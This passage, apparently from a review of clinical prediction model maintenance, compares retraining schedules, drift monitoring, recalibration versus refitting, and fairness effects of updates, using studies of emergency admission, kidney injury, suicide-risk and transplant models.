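Bed managers want to know early how many emergency department patients will need a bed. At Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia, about one visit in five ends in an admission. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed 409,307 visits there from July 2018 to June 2024. Their model estimates each child's probability of admission at triage, when a nurse first assesses the child's urgency. It uses the urgency category, the presenting complaint, the time of arrival, earlier visits and the nurse's free-text notes. It is a stacked model, like the Kansas kidney model.

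The researchers used the first year of records only for training. On the next five years of records, they compared a frozen model with nine retraining schedules, ranging from weekly to every three years, each using a rolling window of earlier visits.

They judged the models by AUROC and by *bed error*, the gap between predicted and actual admissions, averaged over many days. Suppose three children arrive on one day with predicted risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The model predicts a need for 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.2 beds. If the hospital admits two of the children, the prediction is 0.8 beds too low.

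| Retraining schedule | Mean AUROC, 2019–2024 | Mean bed error, beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never (frozen) | 0.822 | 7.69 |

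Yearly retraining removed about 70% of the gap in bed error between the frozen model and the model retrained weekly, and monthly retraining removed 97%. The monthly model's error was 0.15 beds higher than the weekly model's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.34) and would hardly matter to a bed manager. Williams and colleagues call monthly retraining non-inferior, but they tested only whether the schedules differed and set no margin for how much worse would be acceptable.

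They also point out that monthly retraining needs a quarter of the computing time, but one retraining run took about five minutes on their hardware, so the saving is roughly three hours a year. Staff would probably spend more time checking each new model before it replaced the old one, and the simulation leaves that work out.

The five-year averages hide how late the frozen model's problems began.

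| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, frozen | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| AUROC, weekly retraining | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| Bed error, frozen | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Bed error, weekly retraining | 2.47 | 1.78 |

The AUROC of the model retrained weekly also fell, by 0.013. About a quarter of the frozen model's 0.053 loss therefore seems to come from children becoming harder to rank, which no retraining schedule could have prevented. Weekly retraining prevented the remaining 0.039.

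The difference in bed error is much larger. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day in the first half of 2024, and the frozen model predicted about ten too few. Its calibration intercept over the five years was 0.321, which means the real odds of admission were 38% higher than the model's. With weekly retraining, the intercept was 0.034.

### What the bed error leaves out

The reported errors are lower than chance should allow. Even a model with exactly the right risks would miss the daily total, because it can't predict which of the children with a 40% risk will need a bed. The weekly model's Brier score, its average squared error per child, was 0.113. On an average day of 187 visits, the squared errors add up to about 21. If the children's outcomes are independent, the error in the daily total has a standard deviation of √21, or 4.6 beds, and an average size of about 3.7 beds. Yet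 the weekly model's reported error was 2.57 beds over the five years and 1.78 in 2024.

This is probably because days with too many predicted beds cancelled out days with too few. To illustrate their measure, Williams and colleagues describe a model that predicts 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 beds too few on three days and 3.0 too many on the fourth. They ignore the signs and get an average error of 3.0 beds, but keeping the signs would give an average shortfall of only 1.5. Their published figures look more like signed averages, perhaps calculated week by week.

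If so, the bed error measures the model's systematic over- or underprediction. It is a fair way to compare schedules, since retraining can correct systematic error but not chance variation. It is a poor guide to how many spare beds a manager needs, because the prediction would be further off on a typical day. Williams and colleagues compare their error of 2.57 beds with an average absolute error of 4.0 in an earlier model of adult emergency admissions. That comparison is unreliable if errors cancel out in only one of the two figures.

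Retraining didn't prevent larger errors in weeks when the number of visits varied more, either. The weekly model's error was highest, at 5.01 beds, in the third quarter of 2021, when the daily number of visits varied most. Across the simulation, weekly error was strongly correlated with how much the number of visits varied (r = 0.77).

### The change of 2022 and the three-yearly schedule

The frozen model's predictions worsened mainly after January 2022, when Western Australia had its largest number of COVID-19 cases. Williams and colleagues trained a second model to tell, from the triage data alone, whether a visit came from the first training year or from a later period. It could almost completely separate visits from 2022 onwards and first-year visits, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

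The researchers connect the change with the pandemic. But the visits stayed this easy to tell apart until 2024, longer than a wave of infections would last, which suggests a lasting change in how staff sorted patients or recorded them. The features whose link with admission changed most fit this explanation: the urgency category, the presenting complaint, repeat visits and the part of the department to which staff sent the child.

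The admission rate had risen only slightly, from 19.4% in late 2018 to 20.9% in early 2024. A manager who multiplied each day's visits by the old rate would have predicted about three beds too few in 2024. The frozen model predicted about ten too few, so by then using detailed information about each child made the forecast worse than using the old rate alone.

In the first table, three-yearly retraining surprisingly had the same mean AUROC as weekly retraining, 0.843, but more than twice the bed error. The date of the refit probably explains the AUROC. If the schedules started in July 2019, the three-yearly model had its only refit in mid-2022, a few months after the data changed. The two-yearly model, which had the lowest AUROC of the nine schedules, had a refit in mid-2021, just before the change, and not again until mid-2023.

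The late refit couldn't undo the bed error of the first half of 2022, when the three-yearly model was still the original one.

Chance timing also affects other comparisons. Half-yearly retraining had a lower bed error than three-monthly retraining, and two-yearly a lower error than yearly. Because there was only one large change in five years, the order of neighbouring schedules depends on which happened to retrain soon after it. The advantage of monthly over yearly retraining is large enough to trust, but the differences between the longer schedules are too small.

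### A general hospital that kept all its data

Three of the four researchers ran a second replay at a medium-sized hospital for adults and children in the same city. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with a gradient-boosting model trained on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017. They tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time, and compared it with two retrained versions. About 30% of visits ended in admission, which here included transfers to other hospitals.

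| 2018–2023 | Frozen | Half-yearly retraining | Quarterly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Bed error, beds per day | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

These bed errors come from the results section; the abstract lists them under the wrong schedules. They are quarterly averages, and here too overestimates on some days must have cancelled out underestimates on others. The model's bed error in the development data was 0.04, which no model could achieve if every daily error counted in full. The frozen model's 7.42 is therefore mostly systematic error, and it equals about 12% of the hospital's 62 admissions a day.

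The frozen model still ranked patients well, with an average AUROC of 0.875 in the six test years compared with 0.860 in the development data, although the AUROC declined in the later years. Performance was worst on all measures in the first quarter of 2022, when the state's first major COVID-19 wave arrived.

Retraining raised the AUROC by 0.017 to 0.018, but this gain may not come from recent data alone. By the end of 2023, the retrained models had been trained on more than four times as many visits as the frozen one. Williams and colleagues did not train a model on an equally large set of older visits, and Zhou and colleagues' comparison of training windows showed that extra patients can help regardless of how old their data are.

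#### Quarterly or half-yearly

Retraining quarterly instead of half-yearly brought no gain, and the quarterly model's bed error was slightly larger, by 0.46 beds. Comparing the models quarter by quarter could test whether the schedule caused this difference. Both models were refitted on the same visits just before the first and third quarters of each year. The quarterly model had three more months of data only before the second and fourth quarters.

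Williams and colleagues therefore used the first and third quarters as a control and checked whether the gap between the models changed in the other two. It changed by only 0.12 beds (confidence interval −0.71 to 0.46), which implies that the models differed by roughly half a bed even when they had learned from the same data. Randomness in training is the likely cause, so half a bed is about the smallest difference between two schedules that deserves attention in this study.

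#### Rising error despite retraining

Bed error rose over the six years for all three models, even though the AUROC of the retrained ones improved. The researchers suggest that the training data were the cause, since each refit used all visits since 2016 and so gave recent changes little weight. At the quarterly model's last refit, before the final quarter of 2023, the newest three months made up about 3% of its training data.

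The admission rate partly supports this explanation. It stayed between 28% and 32% from 2016 to 2022, then rose from 28.1% in 2022 to 32.5% in 2023. At about 213 visits a day, that is nine more admissions a day. A model trained mostly on data from earlier years would be slow to adjust unless the triage data already reflected the rise.

At the children's hospital, which used a sliding training window, the weekly model's bed error fell between 2019 and 2024. The contrast between the two hospitals suggests that a sliding window keeps predicted risk levels more accurate than an expanding one. But the hospitals also differ in patients, model and retraining frequency, and neither study tried both windows on the same visits. Earlier experiments favoured long histories, but they measured only ranking, so they don't show which window keeps risk levels more accurate.

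### Updating when monitoring finds a fault

A model can be retrained on a fixed schedule, or it can be monitored and updated only when its predictions become less accurate. Researchers in the American veterans' health system compared the two approaches on 90,295 cardiac catheterizations performed between 2013 and 2019. In this procedure, doctors thread a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart and inject contrast dye, which can injure the kidneys. The model predicts which patients will develop this injury.

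| | Updates over the six years | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, frozen | None | 0.75 |
| Yearly retraining | Five refits | 0.94 |
| Updating after monitoring | One refit, two recalibrations | 1.01 |

The frozen model predicted a third more injuries than occurred. Yearly retraining removed most of the error, and monitoring removed almost all of it with fewer and mostly smaller changes.

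This doesn't prove that the timing of the updates made the difference. Elayan and colleagues point out that each yearly model learned only from the previous year's patients, while the monitored model also used data from earlier periods. The two strategies therefore differed in when they updated, how much they changed the model and which patients' data they used.

The yearly model may also have performed worse because it was always a year behind. If the injury rate falls by 6% a year for patients with the same characteristics, a model trained on last year's patients has an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.94, as in the table. A model that is three to five years behind has a ratio between 0.83 and 0.73, which fits the frozen model's 0.75. Monitoring can reduce this lag because it allows updates before the end of the year.

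The correction mattered because the health system uses the predictions to judge its regions. Suppose a region has 10% more kidney injuries than it should, and the model overestimates risk equally everywhere. The region's ratio of observed to predicted injuries would be 1.10 with accurate predictions, but the frozen model lowers it to 1.10 × 0.75 = 0.83, which makes the region look better than average. The frozen model did make most of the 18 regions look better than expected. Under both updating strategies, 16 regions performed as expected and two did increasingly badly.

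#### How a monitoring system decides

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, applied to 1.7 million operations on American veterans. Random forests trained on operations from 2013 predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. From 2014 to 2023, the system worked in three steps.

First, it kept a running calibration curve and adjusted the curve slightly after each new outcome to track the model's recent performance. The distance between a prediction and this curve estimates how wrong the prediction currently is.

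Second, a drift detector called Adwin (adaptive windowing) checked whether these distances had grown by more than chance would explain. It gave an alert only if calibration had worsened, and it returned a window of recent patients who reflected the new situation. The window's length depends on the data, so nobody has to choose in advance how much recent data to use.

Third, a statistical test on the patients in that window selected the smallest sufficient change. The options were to keep the model as it was, adjust the intercept, adjust the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible correction curve. The system never refitted the forests.

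Over ten years the system made twelve updates: two to the mortality model, six to the readmission model and four to the pneumonia model. Refitting all three models every year would have meant about 27. Four of the updates came in 2020 and coincided with unusual outcome rates early in the pandemic. Another four came in 2014, so soon after training that they may have corrected flaws the models had from the start. On test patients from 2013, the mortality and pneumonia models had already predicted about 8% too many events. The system made no updates in 2015, in 2019 or from 2021 onwards.

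The updates kept the calibration of all three models stable. They restored accuracy, measured as the share of patients correctly classified as above or below a fixed risk threshold, only for readmission. Accuracy for death and pneumonia stayed below its original level. Davis and colleagues did not test a fixed schedule on these operations, so their study compares monitoring only with a frozen model.

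#### Monitoring the inputs

Davis and colleagues' system can detect a problem only after outcomes are known. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* instead tests a system that detects shifts in the data, then continues training the existing model on recent patients rather than refitting it from scratch. During the pandemic, this worked better than updating at fixed intervals or keeping the model frozen.

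The best results came from updating the model every 120 days on data from the previous 60 days, a window that allows for delays in collecting and reporting outcomes. Longer windows made the model worse, partly through *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. This is a weakness of continued training, so these results offer little guidance on how many years of data a hospital should use when it refits a model from scratch.

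The size of the advantage is unclear. The reported gain in AUROC over the frozen model is 0.44, which is hard to believe because even if the frozen model had been no better than chance, the updated one would have needed an AUROC of 0.94. A misplaced decimal point is more likely.

The Perth researchers propose combining the two approaches by retraining at least monthly and also whenever the bed error crosses a set limit. None of these studies has tested this combination.

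### How far the results carry over

Frequent retraining was unusually effective in the Perth studies, partly because the hospital learns within hours whether it has admitted a patient. A model retrained on Monday can therefore use Sunday's visits. If the model predicted a one-year outcome, the labels for those visits would not be complete for a year.

Perth Children's Hospital admits about 38 children a day, so in four days it records about as many events as the Chicago HIV clinic does in a year. Refitting the clinic's model every month would add about a dozen patients who dropped out of care each time, far too few to show whether anything had changed.

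Admission also depends on staff decisions, not only on the patient's health. Both studies counted a stay in the short-stay ward as an admission, so a change in how staff use that ward would change the outcome even if the patients stayed the same. Outcomes such as death don't depend on local policy in this way, so models that predict them may need less frequent updates.

Both hospitals are in the same city, and both frozen models deteriorated most around early 2022, so the two studies are closer to one observation of a large disruption than to two independent estimates of how fast models deteriorate. In Scotland, where the records ended in 2018, Liley and colleagues' frozen model showed no comparable decline. The monitored models of surgical risk also went several years without needing a change. A hospital in a calm period would gain less from monthly retraining than Perth did.

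A programme that only needs to rank patients by risk would also gain less from retraining than Perth's bed managers. At the children's hospital, the nine retraining schedules raised the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.022 over the frozen model, and retraining weekly instead of yearly raised it by only 0.006.

Finally, nobody in these replays acted on the predictions. In real use, staff may respond to a model in ways that change its future training data. VUMC, Vanderbilt's medical centre, describes a trial with 4,517 catheterization patients in which some hospitals received coaching and a dashboard of their monthly observed-to-expected kidney injury rates. Each team chose its own preventive measures, and known ones include giving patients more fluids and using less dye. If such measures prevent injuries, a frozen model will overestimate risk. A retrained model will learn the lower risk, but the accuracy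 of its predictions will then depend on the extra care continuing.

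## Experiments on the size of the update: recalibrating or refitting, and which patients are affected

A hospital updating its model also has to decide how much of the model to change. The Perth researchers refitted the whole model at each update, while the veterans' monitoring system only adjusted the model's output. A larger update can correct more kinds of error, but it requires estimating more numbers from the same recent patients.

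### Three sizes of update

A logistic regression with k predictors gives each patient a value on the log-odds scale, which statisticians call the linear predictor (LP):

LP = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₖxₖ

The x's are the patient's characteristics, and the c's are the frozen intercept and coefficients. The three usual updates differ in what they estimate from recent patients' data.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
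|---|---|---|
| Intercept | a + LP | 1 |
| Intercept and slope (logistic recalibration) | a + b × LP | 2 |
| Full refit | d₀ + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + dₖxₖ | k + 1 |

An intercept update sets a so that the predicted risks of the recent patients add up to the number of events among them. For example, if a is −0.266, each patient's odds are multiplied by e^(−0.266), which is 0.766. A predicted risk of 0.20, or odds of 0.25, then becomes odds of 0.192, or a risk of 0.16.

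A recalibration slope below 1 moves high and low predicted risks towards the middle. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.8, a risk of 80% becomes 75% and a risk of 20% becomes 25%. Only a refit can change how patients rank by risk.

Both recalibration methods work on any model that produces a probability. A hospital can recalibrate a random forest by estimating one or two numbers, but refitting it means growing every tree again.

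### A suicide-attempt score in five youth surveys

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared the three updates in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They used five rounds of a national survey that asks American high-school students about health risks every two years. Of the 68,682 students they analysed, 6,855 reported at least one suicide attempt in the past year.

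Their score is a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting. Its 14 predictors include bullying, hopelessness, short sleep and vaping, but not the questions about suicidal thoughts and plans. They fitted the score to the 2015 survey, froze it and applied it to the next four surveys.

| Survey | Students reporting an attempt | AUROC | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
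|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.4% | 0.860 | 0.83 | −0.266 | 1.00 |
| 2019 | 8.9% | 0.856 | 0.92 | −0.115 | 0.99 |
| 2021 | 10.2% | 0.852 | 1.02 | 0.030 | 1.01 |
| 2023 | 9.5% | 0.860 | 0.90 | −0.148 | 1.01 |

The AUROC stayed close to its 2015 value of 0.859 and the slope stayed near 1, but the score overestimated risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023.

The frozen score predicted too many attempts in 2023, even though the attempt rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than in 2015. Students' answers to the 14 questions had changed so much that the score predicted a rise of 1.9 points. But students reported fewer attempts than those with the same answers had in 2015, which cancelled about half of that rise. Scaling the score up in line with the attempt rate would have made its predictions worse.

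Changes in the survey, as well as in the students, could be the cause. The 2023 round used tablets instead of paper, and its response rate was 35%, compared with about 60% in 2015. Ma and colleagues can't separate these effects.

#### Newer models

Ma and colleagues also fitted the same kind of model to each survey and tested it on the next one.

| Tested on | AUROC, 2015 score | AUROC, model from previous survey | Intercept, 2015 score | Intercept, model from previous survey |
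|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.856 | 0.854 | −0.115 | 0.044 |
| 2021 | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.030 | 0.134 |
| 2023 | 0.860 | 0.865 | −0.148 | −0.157 |

The newer model was better calibrated in 2019, worse in 2021 and about the same in 2023. The level of risk had fallen, risen and fallen again, so a model fitted to the latest survey reflected a level that had changed by the next one. This back-and-forth drift does less harm to a frozen model (see the theory section).

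#### How many new outcomes an update needs

In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues treated each later survey as a new population in which they knew only some students' outcomes. They held back a fifth of the survey for testing, updated the score on between 250 and 4,000 students drawn from the rest, and tested it on the held-back fifth. They did this for each fifth in turn and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. They never used students from the same sampling cluster for both updating and testing.

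With 250 students, a refit lowered the median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043 and worsened the Brier score by about 0.005, compared with leaving the score unchanged. The intercept update had a better AUROC and Brier score than the refit in all 50 repetitions of all four surveys.

This is because a typical sample of 250 contained 19 to 27 students who had attempted suicide, and the refit had to estimate at least 31 coefficients and an intercept. Changing the strength of the penalty didn't help. With a weak penalty, between 36% and 98% of the refits produced predictions so extreme that their calibration could not be calculated.

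With 1,000 students, about 80 to 115 of whom had attempted suicide, the refit still ranked students slightly worse than the frozen score did. Ma and colleagues counted a run as well calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of zero and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10.

| Share of runs that were well calibrated, 1,000 students | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | 88% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
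| Intercept and slope | 84% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Full refit | 22% | 54% | 68% | 70% |
| Frozen score | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |

With 2,000 students, the intercept update met the standard in 92% to 100% of runs.

An unnecessary update can make calibration worse. In the 2021 survey, the frozen score was already well calibrated, with an intercept of 0.030. After an intercept update on 1,000 students, the typical error was 0.055, and 16% of the runs no longer met the standard. In 2017, when the frozen score was off by 0.266, the same update reduced the typical error to 0.041. The update adds about the same amount of noise in both cases, so it helps only when the error it corrects is larger than that noise.

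The experiment probably understates this noise. In each run, Ma and colleagues made five updates, one for each fifth of the survey, and measured calibration on all the predictions together, so the five errors partly cancelled, whereas a real programme makes only one update. The standard error of an estimated intercept is roughly 1/√(n × Brier score). Because the survey gives students unequal weights, a sample of 1,000 carries about as much information as 500 equally weighted students. With a Brier score of 0.065, the standard error is about 0.18, and a single update would be within 0.10 of the correct intercept a little less than half the time. The cancellation should help all three types of update, so their order in the table is probably still right.

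#### What kind of score this is

The model classifies past behaviour rather than forecasting future behaviour, because students reported their sadness, bullying and suicide attempts on the same day and largely about the same year. Its steady AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasting future attempts would also maintain its performance over time, though the frozen suicide models tested by Simon and colleagues did.

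The comparison of update sizes is more likely to generalize, because it depends mainly on the number of events and parameters. But the test favoured the smallest update, because the calibration slope had barely changed and the model still ranked patients about as well as before, so a refit had almost nothing left to correct.

### Refitting on sixty deaths

A study of lung transplantation found a similar result for a real forecast. American programmes use the predicted chance of surviving one year after a transplant to help allocate donor lungs. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) fitted a model with 15 parameters to transplants from 2007–2009, then simulated quarterly updates from 2010 to 2015. One-year mortality fell from 17.8% in 2007–2009 to 13.2% in 2010–2015. An average quarter had 456 patients, of whom 60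 died within a year.

| Strategy | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept, on the latest quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope, on the latest quarter | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting every quarter on 60 deaths, or four per parameter, ranked patients by risk less accurately than never updating the model. The calibration slope of 0.02 means that the predictions were far too extreme. When the refit used eight quarters of data, which contain about as many deaths as the original training data, it only matched the recalibrations.

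The model ranked patients poorly from the start, so no strategy had much ranking ability to preserve. Each update in the simulation also used patients from the quarter just before the test, with no allowance for the delay before their outcomes would be known. Real updates would have used older data and corrected for less of the fall in mortality.

### When one number is not enough

Elayan and colleagues simulated the opposite situation, in which the outcome rate, the mix of patients and the effect of a predictor had all changed since the old data. In one version, the new data just met the recommended minimum size for fitting a model, and the old data were three times as large.

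Updating only the intercept of a model fitted to the old data gave a median calibration slope of 0.75. Updating the slope as well brought the median to 1.00, though individual results varied, with 95% of the simulations between 0.74 and 1.29. A new model fitted only to the new data had a median slope of 0.73, so it was no better calibrated than the model with the updated intercept, and it also ranked patients by risk least accurately.

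When nothing had changed between the two datasets, the methods that used old data had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.04 higher than a model fitted to the new data alone at the smallest sample size, but less than 0.01 higher with four times as many patients. A large hospital therefore loses little by refitting on new data alone, but a small one can lose more performance than it had already lost to drift.

### Recalibrating a live model at Vanderbilt

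In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021), Walsh, Johnson and colleagues recalibrated a model while it was running in Vanderbilt's record system. From June 2019 to April 2020, the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days whenever an adult registered for emergency care, a hospital stay or ambulatory surgery. It made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients. Clinicians received no alerts, so the predictions couldn't change the outcomes.

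In the first five months, the predictions were significantly miscalibrated (p = 0.001). Walsh and colleagues fitted an intercept and a slope to the data from those months and applied them to the predictions for the next five, which showed no significant miscalibration on the same test (p = 0.26).

We can learn little about decay over time from this repair, because Walsh and colleagues expected the probabilities to be wrong from the first day. The developers had trained the random forest on a research sample in which about one patient in five had attempted suicide, but in use about one prediction in 900 preceded a recorded attempt.

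The evidence that the update corrected the calibration is also limited, because it consists only of a significance test. With 129 attempts in the whole study, that test could have missed a fair amount of miscalibration in the second half.

The model's larger weakness was that it ranked patients poorly in some settings, and recalibration did not change this. The AUROC for suicide attempts was 0.84 in the adult hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54, barely better than chance, in behavioural health. Walsh and colleagues suggest that most psychiatric patients have the risk factors that separate high-risk from low-risk patients elsewhere, and that psychiatric care itself prevents some attempts. They recommend a separate model for each setting.

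### Letting a test choose the update

The monitoring system of Davis and colleagues uses a statistical procedure to choose the smallest sufficient update, allowing for the uncertainty of a small sample. In simulations, the procedure usually chose the update that theory would suggest for each kind of shift.

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update or a modest recalibration |
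| Outcome rate | Intercept update |
| Links between predictors and outcome | Full refit |

Nobody has to diagnose the shift before using the procedure, which is useful because hospitals rarely know what has changed. But it can be too cautious when the sample is small, and on hospital admissions of American veterans it sometimes chose a simpler update than later performance showed was needed.

An older method for regression models, the closed testing procedure, can err in the other direction. It compares the old model with an intercept update, an intercept-and-slope update and a full refit, and accepts a larger change only if a significance test supports it. When Schnellinger and colleagues applied it to each quarter's transplants, it changed the model in 12 of the 24 quarters, and five of the changes were full refits on about 60 deaths. The procedure's AUROC was 0.575, compared with 0.605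 for updating the intercept every quarter.

With enough data, a test may also select a refit that barely improves predictions. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* updates a model that predicts the outcome of pregnancies of unknown location. On later patients, the Brier score improved from 0.172 to 0.165 with new intercepts, to 0.158 with new slopes as well, and to 0.157 with a full refit. The test selected the refit, although nearly all the gain came from recalibration.

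In their paper on open questions, Davis and colleagues object that such procedures test for statistical differences rather than differences that matter in care. The procedures also don't check whether the chosen update has made the model accurate enough to use.

### One update for men and women

An update that improves predictions on average can affect groups of patients differently. Davis and colleagues also tested their three surgical models, with and without the monitoring system's recalibrations, separately for men, women, Black veterans and White veterans.

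The results vary by model, group and measure:

- In the original readmission model, performance declined by similar amounts for Black and White patients, so the gap between them stayed stable.
- In the original pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both but fell further for Black patients. The updates improved accuracy for both and left the new gap in place.
- The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three original models. The updates nearly restored the original gap for readmission, reduced the widening for death and had no clear effect for pneumonia.
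- Calibration of the original pneumonia model worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which brought the two groups closer together. The updates mostly helped men, and the gap returned.

The last result is probably due to 91% of the operations being on men. Suppose the model is right for women, but men need an intercept adjustment of −0.3. A single adjustment estimated on everyone would be about −0.27. It would nearly fix the predictions for men, but a woman with a true risk of 10% would now receive a prediction of 7.8%. In the veterans' data, women did not lose calibration in this way, but they gained less than men.

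The accuracy gaps are harder to interpret. Accuracy, again the share of patients on the correct side of a risk threshold, was 9 to 13 percentage points higher for women in all three models from the start. Women had fewer complications, which alone tends to raise accuracy at a fixed threshold. But the original models identified a smaller share of the women who later had pneumonia or a readmission than of the men who did, by 18 points for pneumonia and 14 points for readmission.

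Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The study shows that a model's fairness can change after it is introduced, but not how often or in which direction.

### Updating only the patients for whom the model declined

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called SHIFT that looks for the affected patients before anyone changes the model. The user chooses the smallest group and loss of accuracy that matter. SHIFT then works in two stages.

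1. It tests whether any group of at least that size has lost more than the permitted accuracy, and whether the loss comes from a change in the mix of patients or in the risk of patients with given characteristics.
2. If it finds such a group, it tests which small set of variables could account for the loss.

It searches for the group in one part of the data and tests that group in another, so a group that looks bad only by chance is unlikely to pass.

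The researchers tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person has public health insurance. They trained it in Nebraska and applied it in Louisiana, where accuracy was 13.7 percentage points lower. SHIFT found a group, about half of the Louisiana sample, whose accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points, and linked the loss to demographic variables. The researchers then compared retraining the model for everyone with updating it only for this group and these variables.

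| AUROC in Louisiana | Original model | Retrained for everyone | Updated for the affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.748 |
| Group for whom the original model declined | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.677 |
| Group for whom retraining caused a decline | Not reported | 0.418 | 0.664 |

Retraining improved average performance, but the retrained model ranked people in one group worse than chance. The targeted update avoided this and performed slightly better overall.

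The evidence for the harm is weak. The confidence intervals for the harmed group overlap, running from 0.25 to 0.59 with retraining and from 0.47 to 0.84 with the targeted update. The researchers also chose this group because the retrained model did badly there, which favours the targeted update. And because the data come from two states rather than two periods, the test doesn't show that retraining on a hospital's newer patients would do similar harm.

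In a second case, the model didn't need updating. When a readmission model was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1 points. SHIFT flagged the number of earlier emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently, a data problem like the one with the kidney-test codes in the insurance data. Once they corrected it, the loss from the changed patient mix was no longer significant.

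### Untested patients who lose their place on the list

Hospitals often add a new data source when they refit a model. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) studied such an update with 78,475 emergency department visits. Its models estimate three hours after arrival whether a patient will be admitted. The original model used triage data and vital signs.

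The researchers updated the model in two ways, using the same larger set of patients for both. One update refitted the model with its old inputs. The other added laboratory results and an indicator of whether the patient had any, since only 83% of patients did by the third hour. The researchers then listed the 20% of visits with the highest scores to show which patients would get attention. They wrote down what they expected to find before repeating the test on 100,000 visits to a hospital in another city.

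| Admitted patients who were on the list | Refit, old inputs | Refit, laboratory results added | Same, with places reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, all | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| First hospital, untested | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Second hospital, all | 37.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Second hospital, untested | 22.6% | 4.9% | 22.4% |

Adding laboratory results improved the list overall. The list gained about three tested patients who went on to be admitted for every untested patient it lost. But untested patients nearly disappeared from the list, although the update contained no new information about their health. The same happened with gradient-boosted trees.

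Most of the loss came from the indicator. Doctors had tested 92% of the patients they later admitted and 77% of the others, so the model learned that untested patients are less likely to be admitted. That is true on average, and the predicted risks of untested patients as a group became more accurate. The refit with the old inputs predicted that 34% of untested patients would be admitted, the new model predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 23%. A hospital that checked only each group's calibration would have approved this update.

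Adding the laboratory results also made the ranking of untested patients slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.729 compared with 0.733 after the ordinary refit. Older patients are more likely to have results, and the results contain some of the same information as age, so the weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. The regression applied this smaller weight to untested patients too, although they had no results to compensate for it.

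Even the ordinary refit changed the ranking of many patients. Among pairs of untested patients in which one was admitted and the other wasn't, the refit reversed 4.0% of those the original model had ordered correctly and corrected 11.1% of those it had ordered wrongly. About 73% of the pairs were originally in the right order, so the two changes almost exactly cancelled, and the AUROC stayed the same even though about 6% of the pairs changed order. Clinicians who had learned to trust the old scores would notice changes that the usual measures don't show.

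The remedy in the last column of the table keeps the model unchanged and reserves for untested patients the same share of the list that they had after the ordinary refit, about 6% at the first hospital. Changing the model worked less well. For example, freezing the original model and adding only a term for the laboratory results kept the untested patients in the same order relative to one another, but tested patients still moved above them in the ranking, and the list included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were later admitted.

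Using admission as the outcome may exaggerate the effect, because doctors often order tests for patients they already expect to admit. The loss was smaller when the researchers predicted intensive care or death instead. At the second hospital, a list of the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk included 31% of the untested patients who had one of these outcomes, down from 38%. The simulations measured missed alerts rather than harm to patients, since nobody acted on the lists.

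Reserving places also preserves any unfairness in the earlier list. At the first hospital, the list after the ordinary refit included 14.2% of the untested Black patients who were later admitted, compared with 18.8% of the untested patients as a whole. With reserved places, the figure for Black patients fell to 11.7%, because the rule fixes how many untested patients are on the list but not which ones.

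## Experiments with models designed to last without retraining

Every update described so far needs data from recent patients with known outcomes, and someone has to check each new version before staff rely on it. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that lose accuracy more slowly. These models need to be compared with an ordinary model trained on the same patients, to see whether the method helps, and with an ordinary model refitted on newer patients, to see whether it can replace retraining.

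### Learning what stayed constant

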